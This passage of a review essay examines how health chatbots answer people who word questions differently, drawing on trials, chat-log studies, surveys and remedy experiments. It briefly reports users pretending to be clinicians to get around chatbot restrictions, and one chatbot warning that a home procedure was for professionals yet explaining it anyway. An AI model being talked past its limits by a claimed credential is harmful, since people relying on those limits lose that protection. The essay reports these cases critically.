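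Poor communication only partly explains why people chose the wrong level of care. Even with the full scenario, the models were wrong about 44 percent of the time, and Llama 3 alone did not do significantly better than people using it. The gap between models alone and people using them is much larger for naming conditions, but list length may explain some of it. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that lists more is more likely to include a right one.

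### Where the information was lost

When given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time on average, but they did so in only 68.6 percent of conversations with participants, a drop of about 26 percentage points. Participants then named a relevant condition in their final responses even less often, by at least another 34 points. A chatbot that obtained every fact from its users would therefore have prevented less than half of the total drop. Most experiments on wording measure only the chatbot's reply, so they cannot detect the second drop.

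Participants had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0 percent of these were right. Of the conditions participants finally named, 38.7 percent were right, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

To find out what had gone wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, but nine never did. In one conversation about gallstones, the user did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Those details all point towards gallstones, but someone without medical training has no particular reason to know that.

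The models also misread what people wrote. In two conversations, a model wrote mainly about a minor detail in the user's message, "Saudi Arabia" in one case and "pre-eclampsia" in the other. In two more, a model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones after the user supplied further details. One British user got part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

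Some users made it harder for the chatbot to help them. Several asked mostly yes-or-no questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and one deliberately held back information to test the model's suggestions. Two seem to have followed the advice because the chatbot sounded human, and one of them said "the AI seemed pretty confident". But when Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone, one participant steered it back to the right conclusion.

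Thirty conversations can show what kinds of failure occur but not how common each one is. With a sample this small, the true share of incomplete first messages could be anywhere from about 36 to 70 percent.

### Two accounts of the same headache

In one example, two participants used GPT-4o for the same scenario. The patient has a subarachnoid hemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain and can kill quickly. Both participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

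Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistent answers to very similar messages. However, the two messages differed in a medical fact as well as in wording. Only the participant who got the right advice mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, and sudden onset is the classic warning sign of this kind of bleeding. The other participant had read in the scenario that the headache was sudden but left this out, probably without realizing that it mattered.

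The missing detail doesn't excuse the bad advice, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, which the doctors had listed as a relevant condition for this scenario. A doctor would at least have asked how the headache started. It is also uncertain whether the missing detail caused the difference, because each conversation took place only once and GPT-4o might have given the first person different advice on a second try.

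### Education, health literacy and wording in the trial

The trial does not show whether people with low health literacy did worse. The questionnaire before the task covered education, fluency in English, internet use, medical expertise and experience with language models, but not health literacy. Checks on education and the other characteristics are in the supplement, and the article itself reports no results by level of education.

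The trial also provides little evidence about register. Doctors chose conditions whose symptoms people can describe without technical terms, and the scenarios gave participants the words to use. A real patient with stomach pain has to find those words alone, but also knows where it hurts and can answer follow-up questions that the scenario didn't cover. Real patients might therefore do better than the participants in some ways and worse in others.

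Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants. These simulated users did considerably better than real people, naming a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time and choosing the right level of care 57.3 percent of the time. How often they named a relevant condition in a given scenario was unrelated to how often real people did. They were also much too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated users chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. These differences are a reason to be cautious about other results from simulated patients, although newer simulators may be more realistic.

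Exam scores predicted users' results no better. The researchers tested the models on 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80 percent while the people using it scored below 20 percent.

All three chatbots date from 2024. A model from late 2026 would probably ask better questions and give better advice, but that might not help people choose between its suggestions.

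### What people type into chatbots

In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) studied what people ask chatbots about health when no researcher has given them a task. They searched two large public collections of chatbot conversations and found about 11,000 in which people sought health information, containing 25,000 user messages. Gemini 1.5 Pro did most of the selecting and labeling. When people checked its work, about 85 percent of the conversations it selected belonged in the set, and 84 percent of its labels were right.

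The messages averaged 24 tokens, or about 18 English words. In 55 percent of the conversations, the user wrote only once, so the chatbot usually had no chance to correct a bad first answer. Users asked for information almost four times as often as they did anything else, such as describing their symptoms. Mental health was an exception, as people often began by explaining what was troubling them.

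These messages are closer in length to the one-sentence questions in MIRA than to the long Reddit posts in SPQA, but they are less tidy. One example message lists dizziness, a runny nose, trouble breathing, boredom and a lack of appetite, and asks what is wrong. The message is difficult, even though all its words are easy to understand, because the one potentially dangerous symptom, trouble breathing, is in the middle of the list, next to boredom.

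People also left out facts that would have changed the answer. One user asked how to lower a lab result and only later mentioned that a doctor had said it was genetic and that nothing could be done about it. A chatbot could have answered the first message with good general advice that would have been useless to this person.

About 23 percent of the messages asking about treatment were leading questions, which ask whether a particular drug will work instead of which treatment would be best. Two clinicians independently read 75 of these. One judged that 26 asked about an inappropriate treatment and the other that 28 did, but they agreed on only 18. In one conversation, a parent wanted to perform a medical procedure on a child at home. The chatbot warned that only professionals should do it, then explained how to do it. GPT-5 gave a similar response about the splinter in the study by Sambara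 and colleagues.

Paruchuri and colleagues did not assess the quality of the chatbots' answers, partly because some of the conversations were already years old. They also knew little about the users and could not always tell a well-informed patient from a student or a researcher. Some people pretended to be clinicians to get around a chatbot's restrictions, which makes technical wording an even less reliable sign of health literacy. The users may not be typical either, since they wrote in English and people tend to be more guarded when they know their conversations will become public.

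### Unsafe answers to common questions

For *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), Draelos, Afreen and colleagues collected 222 questions that search engines suggest to users, such as what to do about a constipated child or how to treat acne in pregnancy. About a third concerned general adult medicine, a third children's health and a third women's health. In late 2024, the researchers put each question to the public versions of four chatbots, with no further instructions. A physician then rated the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

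An answer was problematic if it was worse than what a qualified specialist would write, and unsafe if acting on it could harm the patient. The share of problematic answers was 21.6 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 27.5 percent for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 31.5 percent for GPT-4o and 43.2 percent for Llama 3. Claude's answers were unsafe 5.0 percent of the time, compared with 13.1 percent for Llama and 13.5 percent for GPT-4o.

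The most common fault was failing to ask the patient for important information. In response to a question about a constipated child, GPT-4o suggested giving a baby water or diluted fruit juice, although babies under six months should not have water. All four chatbots gave problematic answers to a question about a pregnant woman who was bleeding, because the advice depends on how far along the pregnancy is. A parent who knew that age mattered might have mentioned it, and this is probably one way people who know less about health get worse answers. But nobody asked the chatbots the same questions with the age included, so the study can't show how much difference that would have made.

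Only one physician rated each answer, and another might have disagreed. In the study by Paruchuri and colleagues, the two clinicians who read the leading questions flagged 36 between them but agreed on only half. The comparison between chatbots is more reliable than the error rates, because the same physician rated all four answers to each question.

Draelos and colleagues estimate that chatbots give more than two million unsafe answers a month in the United States. They applied Claude's 5 percent rate of unsafe answers to 43 million questions. The rate for all health questions is probably lower, because they deliberately left out of their test questions asked only for knowledge, such as whether adults can catch a disease from a child, which are less dangerous. They also counted only one question a month from each of the 43 million people, which tends to make the estimate too low.

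### Why these studies cannot isolate wording

Draelos and colleagues warn that patients with limited health literacy may get systematically worse advice, citing earlier research on typos. They can't test this with their own data, because every question appears in only one wording, with correct grammar and punctuation. The questions also come from a search engine's suggestions, which are common phrasings and leave out odd or confused ones.

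The chat logs contain far more variety, but comparing plain messages with technical ones would still not isolate the effect of wording, because the people writing them may need different answers. Someone who uses a technical term may already have a diagnosis and want to discuss treatment, while someone who writes in plain words may have a new symptom. A comparison within MIRA's 300 real posts would have the same problem.

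### How common limited health literacy is

Estimates of how many people have limited health literacy depend heavily on how researchers measure it. Ayre, Cvejic and McCaffery (2025), in *Use of ChatGPT to obtain health information in Australia, 2024*, surveyed 2,034 adults from a nationally representative panel and asked how confident they were about filling out medical forms by themselves. Of these, 10.9 percent gave answers indicating limited or marginal health literacy. In the Californian study of diabetes patients by Balyan and colleagues, as many as 53 percent reported some limitation.

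The patients in California were not a sample of the general public. The measure matters too, because confidence with forms is a small part of health literacy as ODPHP defines it. A person can fill out a form easily and still be unable to tell whether a chatbot's advice applies to them, so the Australian figure may well be too low. Neither figure shows how limited health literacy varies with age, income or language.

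### Who uses chatbots for health

Use of AI for health information has grown quickly. In June 2024, Ayre and colleagues found that 9.9 percent of Australian adults had asked ChatGPT a health question in the previous six months. A US poll by KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, found that 29 percent of adults used AI for health information at least monthly in May 2026, up from 17 percent two years earlier. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports that 34 percent of US adults used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons by June 2026. A quarter of all adults used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15 percent used them to help decide whether to see a doctor.

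More educated people use chatbots more, but so do people with lower health literacy, at least in the two surveys that measured it. These are the Australian survey and *Are older adults using ChatGPT for medical advice?* (Reading Turchioe, Shamnath and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 574 Americans aged 50 and over. The Australian figures in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Survey | Group | Used a chatbot for health |
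|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | High school or less | 23% |
| Pew Research Center | College degree | 44% |
| Reading Turchioe and colleagues | High school or less | 50% |
| Reading Turchioe and colleagues | Graduate degree | 76% |
| Reading Turchioe and colleagues | Adequate health literacy | 60% |
| Reading Turchioe and colleagues | Inadequate health literacy | 79% |
| Ayre and colleagues | Adequate health literacy | about 9% |
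| Ayre and colleagues | Limited or marginal health literacy | about 17% |

This is a little surprising, because one would expect people with less education to have lower health literacy on average. One explanation is that people who find health information confusing have more reason to ask a chatbot to explain it. In the American survey, the link with health literacy remained after the researchers adjusted for education, age, income and insurance.

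The evidence is not strong, though. The American participants came from an online research panel, so they were probably more comfortable with technology than most people their age. The share with adequate health literacy is also inconsistent, at 71 percent in the paper's text but 80 percent (460 of 572 people) in a table. In Australia, only about 34 of the 187 people who had asked ChatGPT a health question had limited or marginal health literacy. The researchers did not adjust that comparison for language, and people who spoke a language other than English at home were also more likely to use ChatGPT. Some of them may have lacked confidence with medical forms because the forms were in English.

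The education gap is uncertain too. KFF's May 2026 poll found a much smaller gap than Pew did, with about three in ten people at every education level using AI for health at least monthly. Still, people with low health literacy seem to make up a substantial share of chatbot users. In the Australian figures, they were nearly one in five of those who asked ChatGPT about health.

Some users have no easy way to check an answer with a doctor. In an earlier poll by KFF (2026), conducted in February and March, 19 percent of people who used AI for health gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, as did 32 percent of those with household incomes under $40,000. In a survey described in HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026), 14 percent of recent users had been unable to pay for a doctor's visit. KFF also found that 58 percent of people who asked AI about their physical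 health later followed up with a doctor. A bad answer is more dangerous for those who didn't, though some of them no doubt had questions that didn't need a doctor.

### Trust, checking and understanding

In the Pew Research Center survey, 95 percent of people who use chatbots for health information found it at least somewhat helpful. In KFF's earlier poll, 69 percent of people who had asked AI about their physical health trusted it to provide reliable health information, compared with 18 percent of those who hadn't.

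The trial by Bean and colleagues suggests that such opinions are a poor guide to whether a chatbot has helped. Participants who used GPT-4o were less likely than the control group to name a relevant condition, but they were more likely to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, and about as confident in judging how urgent the case was.

In KFF's May poll, 56 percent of adults were confident they could tell whether health information from a chatbot was true or false, and the share was higher among college graduates. The poll did not test whether they could, so graduates may be better at it or only more confident.

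Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, measured both people's opinions and what they did with a chatbot's answers. They gave 57 people true-or-false health questions and a chatbot that linked to its sources but was sometimes wrong. The chatbot wrote in either a friendly or a scientific style. Seventeen participants had low health literacy, 18 had medium and 22 had high.

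Two-thirds of the participants never clicked on a source. People with low health literacy clicked less often than those with high health literacy when using the friendly chatbot, but more often when using the scientific one. They also saw more risk in relying on the scientific chatbot than on the friendly one. The unfamiliar style may have made them more careful, which would favor technical answers, or they may have clicked because they were confused, since some participants found the scientific version hard to understand.

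The finding about clicks is fragile in any case. The model estimates 18 coefficients from only 57 people, and some of them are implausibly large. In the corresponding analysis of source-page views, one coefficient alone would multiply the expected number of views by a 36-digit number. This usually happens when some groups contain too few people. Most participants also never viewed the source pages, while four viewed them more than 20 times each.

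Neither the chatbot's style nor the participants' health literacy significantly affected how often they followed the chatbot or got the answer right. But the low-literacy group had only 17 people, so the study could easily have missed a difference that matters. Degachi and colleagues also cite a more encouraging result from before modern chatbots. In 2016, Bickmore and colleagues found that a conversational search tool helped people with low health literacy find clinical trials online, which they had previously been unable to do.

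The participants' explanations show how someone can misinterpret a chatbot's answer. In one case, the chatbot correctly listed headache and fatigue as symptoms. The participant reasoned that these could cause dizziness and wrongly marked a statement about dizziness as true. Another participant read that more than 600 mg of a substance raised the risk of heart disease, and decided that 500 mg must do so too because it was "near that". The chatbot's answer in this second case was wrong, and the participant reached the right answer by accident. Someone using a checklist for information loss would have found nothing missing from either reply, because the first included the symptoms and the second included the dose, but the participants did not use this information as written.

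## Remedies and standards of fair treatment

Whether a chatbot treats people fairly depends on what should stay the same when they word a question differently. This could be the whole answer, only its medical substance, or what people understand after reading it.

One person might ask MIRA's question about the HPV vaccine using the term "9-valent HPV vaccine", and another using "9-type HPV shot". If a chatbot tells both that vaccination induces neutralizing antibodies against nine types of the virus and that the recommended ages are 9 to 26, they get the same answer, but the second person may not know what neutralizing antibodies are. The chatbot could instead tell that person that the shot trains the body to block nine types of the virus, and give the same ages. This would change only the wording, but the person might still wrongly conclude that the shot clears an infection they already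 have. To prevent this, the chatbot would need to add a warning that the first person may not need, and the two answers would then differ in substance.

Giving everyone the same answer is the easiest standard to check, and it doesn't require the model to guess anyone's education. Medicine has a similar standard, called health literacy universal precautions, in which doctors speak plainly to all patients because they can't reliably tell who is struggling to understand. But one answer rarely suits everyone. Some people can't follow clinical language, and a very plain answer may frustrate a nurse who wants the details.

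The argument for keeping only the substance of answers the same is that people's decisions depend on the facts, and a researcher can check those against a list. But someone has to choose which facts go on the list, and MIRA's lists came from questions in clinical language.

Equal understanding is the standard closest to the purpose of health information, which is to help people decide, but it is also the hardest to meet. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) describes a trial in which 4,563 people read either original or simplified texts on subjects including medicine, law and finance. The simplification, designed to lose as little content as possible, raised the share of correct answers to comprehension questions by a modest 3.9 percentage points. It therefore seems reasonable to expect developers to keep the substance of answers the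 same in all cases, and to test understanding with real people where a mistake would be dangerous.

### An instruction to preserve the substance

Xu and colleagues tried to keep the substance of the answers the same by using a system prompt, a standing instruction that a model receives before the user's question. They asked for a direct answer, plain explanations, relevant thresholds and timelines, warning signs and specific next steps, and they banned stock disclaimers. They then ran all 4,320 MIRA prompts through the five models again.

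| Model | Information loss without the instruction | With it | Change | Change in usefulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.323 | 2.139 | −0.184 | −0.22 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2.245 | 2.117 | −0.128 | −0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.947 | 2.883 | −0.064 | −0.11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.295 | 2.268 | −0.027 | −0.02 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.159 | 2.213 | +0.054 | −0.05 |

The instruction covers much the same things as the judge's rubric, so some of the improvement may be specific to this test. DeepSeek's answers lost more information in 892 cases and less in 683. One answer about hives added emergency warning signs but dropped the explanation of how the allergic reaction releases histamine and why antihistamines help.

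Xu and colleagues suspect that the instruction led DeepSeek to compress its answers. A simpler possibility is that DeepSeek followed one line of the instruction more closely than the other models did. That line rules out complex explanations of mechanisms for simple, low-risk questions. Every question in MIRA is low-risk, and the judge marks answers down for omitting a mechanism.

The results don't show whether the instruction made the models fairer. Xu and colleagues report its effect only as an average over all wordings, even in the appendix, so it is unknown whether the gap between questions with low and high literacy signals narrowed. If the instruction helped both groups equally with Claude, questions with a low signal would score about 2.21, which is better than the 2.25 that questions with a high signal scored without the instruction. People who sound uninformed would then get fuller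 answers than before, but the gap between the groups would still be 0.15. The researchers could calculate the actual gap from the answers they already have.

Switching to a medical model is not a dependable remedy either. Xu and colleagues also tested two medical models. Llama3-Med42-8B left out more than any of the five general models, with severe losses in 35 percent of its answers, compared with 8 percent for HuatuoGPT-3-32B.

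### Asking for simpler text

Patients can also ask for plain language themselves. Will, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Readability of Online Patient Education Materials Using Large Language Models*, pasted 60 web pages from three American health charities into free chatbots and asked for a fifth-grade version. *Assessing the accuracy and readability of ChatGPT 4.0's original and simplified responses* covers 30 answers about a hip operation. The table gives Flesch-Kincaid grades. Those for the web pages are averages of the published figures for the three charities.

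| Text | Request | Model | Grade before | Grade after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charities' web pages | Fifth-grade level | ChatGPT (2024) | 8.5 | 6.3 |
| Charities' web pages | Fifth-grade level | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| Charities' web pages | Fifth-grade level | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.5 | 4.0 |
| Answers about hip surgery | Simpler text | ChatGPT 4.0 | 11.1 | 8.2 |
| Answers about hip surgery | Sixth-grade level | ChatGPT 4.0 | 11.1 | 7.1 |

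Will and colleagues' main figures are higher because they average three readability formulas. By that average, the pages fell from grade 10.1 to 7.6 with ChatGPT, 6.6 with Gemini and 5.6 with Claude.

They found inaccuracies in only 4 of the 180 simplified texts, but one was serious. The original page said a certain kind of harmless breast lump can be painful, and Claude's version said these lumps "won't hurt you". A woman whose lump hurts could conclude she has something worse.

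The low error rate is also weak evidence of completeness, because the reviewers checked for changed meanings, not omissions. Claude cut the cancer charity's pages from an average of 954 words to 248, and may have removed a good deal of advice. In the hip surgery study, asking for a sixth-grade level produced text that was easier to read and longer than the text produced by asking for simpler wording (518 words against 343, from an original 739). Naming a grade may therefore be the better request, though length is only a rough guide to content.

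Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Readability and DISCERN Quality of Osteoporosis Education Materials Generated by ChatGPT*, measured what simplification left out. They asked four models for comprehensive material on osteoporosis for readers with low, moderate or high health literacy. Three of the models wrote the low-literacy version at grade 4.0 to 5.8, while ChatGPT-4o wrote it at grade 10.4. Clinicians then scored the texts against treatment guidelines, giving the low-literacy texts 69.7 percent of the available points and the high-literacy texts 78.3 percent. Most of the faults were omissions, such as the names of drugs or the bone-density thresholds used in screening.

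So a model can leave out substance when given the reader's literacy level, even when explicitly asked to be comprehensive. The evidence is thin, though, because there was only one combined text for each model and level. The paper also dates the texts to March 2025, but two of the models it names, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, were released months later, so either the date or the names must be wrong.

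Requests for plain language can fail in other ways. TechTarget's *Paid medical chatbots better at health literacy than free ones* describes a study of cancer questions in which asking for answers at a sixth-grade level raised the reading ease of free ChatGPT's answers from 52.6 to 71.6, above the paid version's usual 62.5. But ChatGPT sometimes responded as if the user were a sixth grader, and suggested talking to a parent or a trusted teacher.

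The method also works less well in German. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve the Readability of German Online Medical Texts*, Miftaroski, Zowalla and colleagues (2026) asked four chatbots from 2024 to simplify 60 texts without reducing the content. On a German scale that roughly matches years of schooling, Microsoft Copilot did best, lowering the average from 11.2 to 9.0, while Le Chat raised it to 11.7. None of the four reached the target of 8. In a pilot, the researchers had written the request in the first person, as someone without medical knowledge who hadn't understood a text about strokes. That wording made the results harder to read, which is discouraging because a real patient might ask that way.

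All of this depends on the patient knowing to ask. Miao and colleagues instead suggest, but did not test, a layered format with a plain summary first and optional detail below. This would give everyone the same content without the chatbot having to guess their education.

### Clarifying questions

Simpler wording can't supply a fact the patient never mentioned. Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026), in *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*, built a program that sits between the user and the chatbot. It uses a map of medical knowledge to work out which answers are still possible, asks the user a few questions to distinguish between them, and passes the replies to the chatbot. The researchers tested it with five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 1,034 cases with some symptoms withheld.

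With the questions, the models put the exact diagnosis first in 58 to 71 percent of cases, compared with at most 11 percent without them. This gain is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers had removed the information needed to reach the exact diagnosis. Someone who answered "viral sinusitis" every time would have been right in 29 percent of cases. The models could often name the broad type of illness without the questions, and that accuracy improved much less, from 75–84 percent to 89–91 percent.

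In a second test, the models had to judge whether a food was safe for someone with an undisclosed health condition. Clarifying questions cut the number of unsafe foods that Claude Opus 4.8 approved from 42 to 6, out of 186. Gemini 3.1 Pro approved more unsafe foods, 26 instead of 5, but also stopped forbidding some safe ones.

The study didn't vary register or health literacy, and real people don't always answer a chatbot's questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) reports four studies of a chatbot designed to ask users questions. In one, the chatbot placed its questions at varying points in long answers, and only 1 of 10 participants answered any directly. One participant took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". In the last study, the chatbot showed its questions in a separate column from its answers. The 130 participants, who asked about their own health, found it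 more helpful and better tailored to their situation than an ordinary chatbot, but had no clear preference about which to use next time.

Those results measure satisfaction, not accuracy. Sixty-one percent of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, so the results may not apply to people with low health literacy. The first result matters for MIRA's instruction, which allows at most one or two questions, in a single sentence at the end of the answer. A patient who struggles with long texts might not read that far.

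### Translating lay terms and searching in several wordings

Another remedy is to turn the patient's words into clinical language before the model reasons about the case. Singh and colleagues tried this on their retold exam cases. When Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, first rewrote each case, its accuracy on cases told in the patients' voices rose from 52.4 to 60.1 percent, while its accuracy on those in the clinical voice slipped from 66.8 to 65.4 percent. The gap shrank from 14.3 points to 5.3. This is the clearest evidence that a remedy can narrow a gap between wordings rather than just raise average accuracy.

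Abbasian and colleagues got worse results from rephrasing. When the models reworded a question before answering, they did no better at diagnosis overall, and GPT-5.5 approved 65 unsafe foods instead of 22. The two findings are compatible because Singh and colleagues' cases contained every fact, so a rewrite could make those facts clearer, whereas Abbasian and colleagues had removed the facts that mattered. Rewording can turn "sugar problems" into "diabetes", but it can't restore a missing fact such as the name of the "morning pill".

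For systems that look up documents, the obvious remedy, so far only a proposal, is to search in both the patient's words and clinical terms. It might help, since Yun and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that models were much better at citing relevant references for expert questions than for lay ones. Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, tested retrieval on ten sets of medical questions with five older open-weight models, using each question only as written. Retrieval usually changed the scores by no more than one or two points, whether the documents were research abstracts or answers from a public forum. The largest gain on open-ended questions came on a set written for experts. If models make so little use of what they retrieve, finding better documents for lay questions may not help much, at least with models of that generation.

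### What developers measure

The best-known test of chatbots' health answers is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, whose company sells a medical assistant, describe how it works. It has 5,000 conversations with laypeople and health professionals, and doctors wrote a list of criteria for each one. A criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points:

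score = points for all criteria met ÷ total of the positive points available

Negative scores count as 0. In one example, a user asks about a hemophilia patient with a bleed that won't stop. The answer earns 7 points for mentioning fluids but loses 10 for not telling the user to call for emergency help, and it misses two other criteria worth 18 points. The total is −3 out of a possible 25, so the score is 0.

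Two of HealthBench's seven themes are directly relevant to wording: whether the model asks for missing information, and whether it fits its language and depth of explanation to a layperson or a professional. The second could conflict with MIRA, because a model that learns to give laypeople less depth may also learn to leave out thresholds and mechanisms. HealthBench measures completeness separately, which should limit this. But it doesn't include the same question in two wordings, so a model could score well on average while giving some people less information.

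Newer tests haven't closed this gap. HealthBench Professional, the successor, covers clinicians' tasks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (November 2026) comes closer. Its criteria include whether the intended audience can understand the language and whether answers change inappropriately when only the person's demographic group changes. Applying the second criterion to health-literacy signals would make a test like MIRA.

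Any such test also needs a reliable way to spot omissions. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compares model judges with clinicians on individual omissions. A model judge and a doctor can both rate an answer as incomplete, but because of different omissions, so a close match between their overall scores may be misleading.

### Legal duties

The main plain-language and discrimination laws barely cover this problem. In the United States, the Plain Writing Act of 2010 applies to federal agencies, not to private chatbots. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. It could apply to a hospital that offers its patients a chatbot, but usually not to a company that offers one directly to the public. Low health literacy is not one of these grounds, so a patient would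 have to show that the chatbot's response to plain wording disadvantaged a protected group.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to make clear that people are dealing with an AI, but this does not make the answers more complete. Miao and colleagues write that the Act may class patient education by language models as high-risk, and that guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration is still pending. ODPHP's idea of organizational health literacy fits chatbot companies well, but it is a public health goal, not a legal duty.

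### Doctors' messages and web search

Doctors don't necessarily adapt their writing to each patient either. *Language complexity of patient-physician chat communication on hypertension control* analyzed chats between German medical practices and patients with high blood pressure. The practices' messages were very easy to read, with an average reading ease score of 92.6, and 88.9 percent of the practices used simple or very simple language. The difficulty of the messages was not associated with the patients' education. The practices seem to have written plainly to nearly everyone, much as universal precautions recommend. But these chats were about managing blood pressure, and the practices' automated messages scored only 41.4, so their longer explanations might have been harder to read too.

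Schillinger, McNamara and colleagues (2017) planned to use messages between patients and clinicians to study whether doctors adapt when patients' literacy varies more widely, but their paper, *The Next Frontier in Communication and the ECLIPPSE Study*, describes only the study's design.

Doctors can check in person whether a patient has understood, for example by asking them to repeat the advice in their own words, a method called teach-back. According to *Quality, Empathy, and Readability of AI Chatbot Responses to the Survivorship Needs*, chatbots don't do this unless prompted. Doctors don't always check either. *How doctors make themselves understood in primary care consultations*, a study of video recordings, found that doctors used plain language and pictures but followed only some of the recommended precautions.

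In the newest comparison, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), doctors rated written answers from GPT-5.5 Instant above those that other doctors had written with unlimited time and internet access. They also found that the model failed less often than those doctors to ask for missing context. OpenAI chose the conversations and the criteria. It gives no results by the user's wording or health literacy, so a doctor might still treat plain and technical questions more equally than the model does.

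Web search is unfair in a different way. Everyone who opens a page sees the same text, but people's wording affects which page they find, as the search for "flat head" showed. The text is also often hard to read. Even the charities' pages that Will and colleagues collected were at about a tenth-grade level. Still, in the trial by Bean and colleagues, people who mostly used search engines and trusted websites were better at naming a relevant condition than people who used the chatbots of 2024. A comparison with current chatbots would need to include enough people with low health literacy to show whether they benefit as much as everyone else.
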